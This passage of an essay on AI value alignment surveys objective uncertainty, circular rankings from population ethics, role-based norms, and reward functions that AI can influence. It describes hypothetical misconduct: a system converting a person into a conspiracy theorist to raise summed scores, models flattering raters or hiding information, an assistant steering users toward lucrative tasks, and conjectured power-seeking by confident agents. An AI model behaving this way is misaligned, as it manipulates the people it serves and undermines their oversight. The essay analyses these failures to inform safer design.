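An AI could allow for the possibility that its objective is incomplete. Suppose the AI planning Nora's week thinks there is a 50% chance that she values company as much as gardening and reading, and otherwise not at all. It then maximises

√a + √b + ½√c,

which gives four hours of gardening, four of reading and one with Ruth. The true value is 5.00, compared with 4.24 when the AI ignored company altogether.

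Asking Nora would be better still. Without asking, the AI's plan has an expected value of 4.50. If it asks and she says company matters, it can plan the week worth 5.20, and if she says it doesn't, the week worth 4.24. The average is 4.72, so the AI should ask unless the inconvenience to her outweighs the gain of 0.22.

A rough brain reading could be very useful to such an AI. If Nora's brain responded strongly whenever someone mentioned Ruth, the AI could consider it more likely that she values company, and ask her. The decoder would not have to be accurate, because her answer could correct it.

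The AI's uncertainty doesn't protect her if it has never considered something she wants. If it assigns zero probability to company mattering to her, it has no reason to ask her about it. It also stops asking once it becomes confident, whether or not it is right. And because it averages over possible utility functions, it is still maximising a single function, their average.

### Rankings that go in a circle

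Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He draws on population ethics, which compares worlds with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a theorem about such worlds.

| World | Who lives there | A judgement many people would accept |
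|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with excellent lives | At least as good as world 4, because quality of life matters |
| 2 | The same people, even better off, plus many others whose lives are barely worth living | At least as good as world 1, because nobody loses and the added lives are worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all with equal lives slightly better than those of its worst-off | At least as good as world 2, because it is more equal |
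| 4 | As many people as in world 3, all slightly better off but with lives still barely worth living | Better than world 3, because everyone is better off |

A utility function that respected all four judgements would need

u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ u(3) < u(4) ≤ u(1),

which is impossible because u(1) would have to be less than itself. Learning from people doesn't remove the conflict, since someone who holds all four views will give answers that go in the same circle.

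Some philosophers give up one of the judgements. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into an AI while people disagree about it so deeply. He would rather have the AI represent the doubt, which it could do by leaving some pairs of worlds unranked. It would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three determine the fourth.

Alternatively, the AI could give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' chances of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. In a circle of *m* judgements, at least one must have a chance of 1/*m* or more. Eckersley suggests that the AI act only when the leading option is ahead by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 50 percentage points, it would ask if it gave one option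 a 70% chance of being better and the other 30%.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, while agents uncertain about their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either. The second is more doubtful, because power would help an agent achieve almost any objective it might turn out to have.

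### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They accept reward functions for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. A tea robot that learns from Nora's error responses would also be reasonable, because the task is small and she can see the results.

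A general-purpose assistant would instead aim to meet the standard of a good assistant. It would admit when it was unsure what Nora wanted. When she faced a hard choice, such as the one between her two job offers, it would help her understand the options without deciding which was best, much as Chang proposes. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people for her. It would still learn her preferences, perhaps with the help of brain data, but satisfying them would be only part of its objective.

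Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about a standard for answers rather than about what the raters want from life.

This approach greatly reduces what an AI would need to find in anyone's brain. A human assistant can do good work without knowing how the employer would rank every possible future. But someone still has to set the standards for a good assistant, and people who disagree about what to value may also disagree about what an assistant should refuse. Norms for familiar roles may also give little guidance once an AI can do things no assistant has done before.

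### When the AI changes what people want

An AI that tried to maximise a reading from Nora's brain could also succeed by changing Nora. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob and a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would score the first exposure at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further exposure at +100. His scores would add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises this total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

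Rewarding an AI for the subjective value a decoder detected at each moment would create the same incentive. Better scanning wouldn't help, because the converted Bob really does want the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
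| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any successful persuasion pays |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views or produce a life the later person dislikes |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
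| The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

An AI that serves Nora's present wishes, as in the third row, could still harm her, even though it seems to have no reason to change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it long after he had come to hate it.

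Carroll and colleagues suggest that common methods for training language models on human ratings resemble the second row of the table. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a simple solution but are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts.

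In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating the AI's influence on preferences as the central problem of alignment. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants to lasting values, and as partly constructed through interaction. They want designers to ensure that when people's preferences change, the changes are ones those people would endorse on reflection, rest on good evidence and don't come from manipulation. These aims are sensible, but someone would still have to decide what Nora would endorse on reflection, which was also the difficulty with simulating her.

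### Acting as if there were one objective

A defender of complete targets could reply that a very capable AI will act as if it had one objective, whatever its designers intend. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Agents that violate the axioms risk making trades that leave them worse off, like the ones with Nora's job offers, so a capable AI would presumably learn to satisfy the axioms. It may then end up with a bad utility function if its designers haven't given it a good one.

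Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the losing trades in the same way that Nora could. They add that, for many utility functions, consistent maximisation would take an impractical amount of computation, and that acting *as if* one had a utility function means very little, because even a program that does nothing maximises some function. The danger to Nora's last hour with Ruth comes from an AI that keeps searching for ways to raise its score, and the axioms don't imply that an AI will do this.

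The reply is stronger against an AI that works across many tasks. Suppose designers give an assistant a separate reward function for each kind of request and train it to maximise the total. It earns 9 for ordering tea and 4 for sorting out a tax return. The assistant then has one overall objective, and it can score higher by steering Nora towards asking it to order tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making the assistant's preferences incomplete, so that it tries to do each task well but has no preference about which tasks she gives it. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

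An AI with wide powers would also have to make trade-offs. If it decides consistently where to put housing and where to leave forest, an observer could work out the rate at which it trades one for the other, even if it has no complete target. But the AI doesn't need every such rate before it starts work. It could ask the people who live there to choose between the houses and the forest, provided it recognises that the choice should be theirs.
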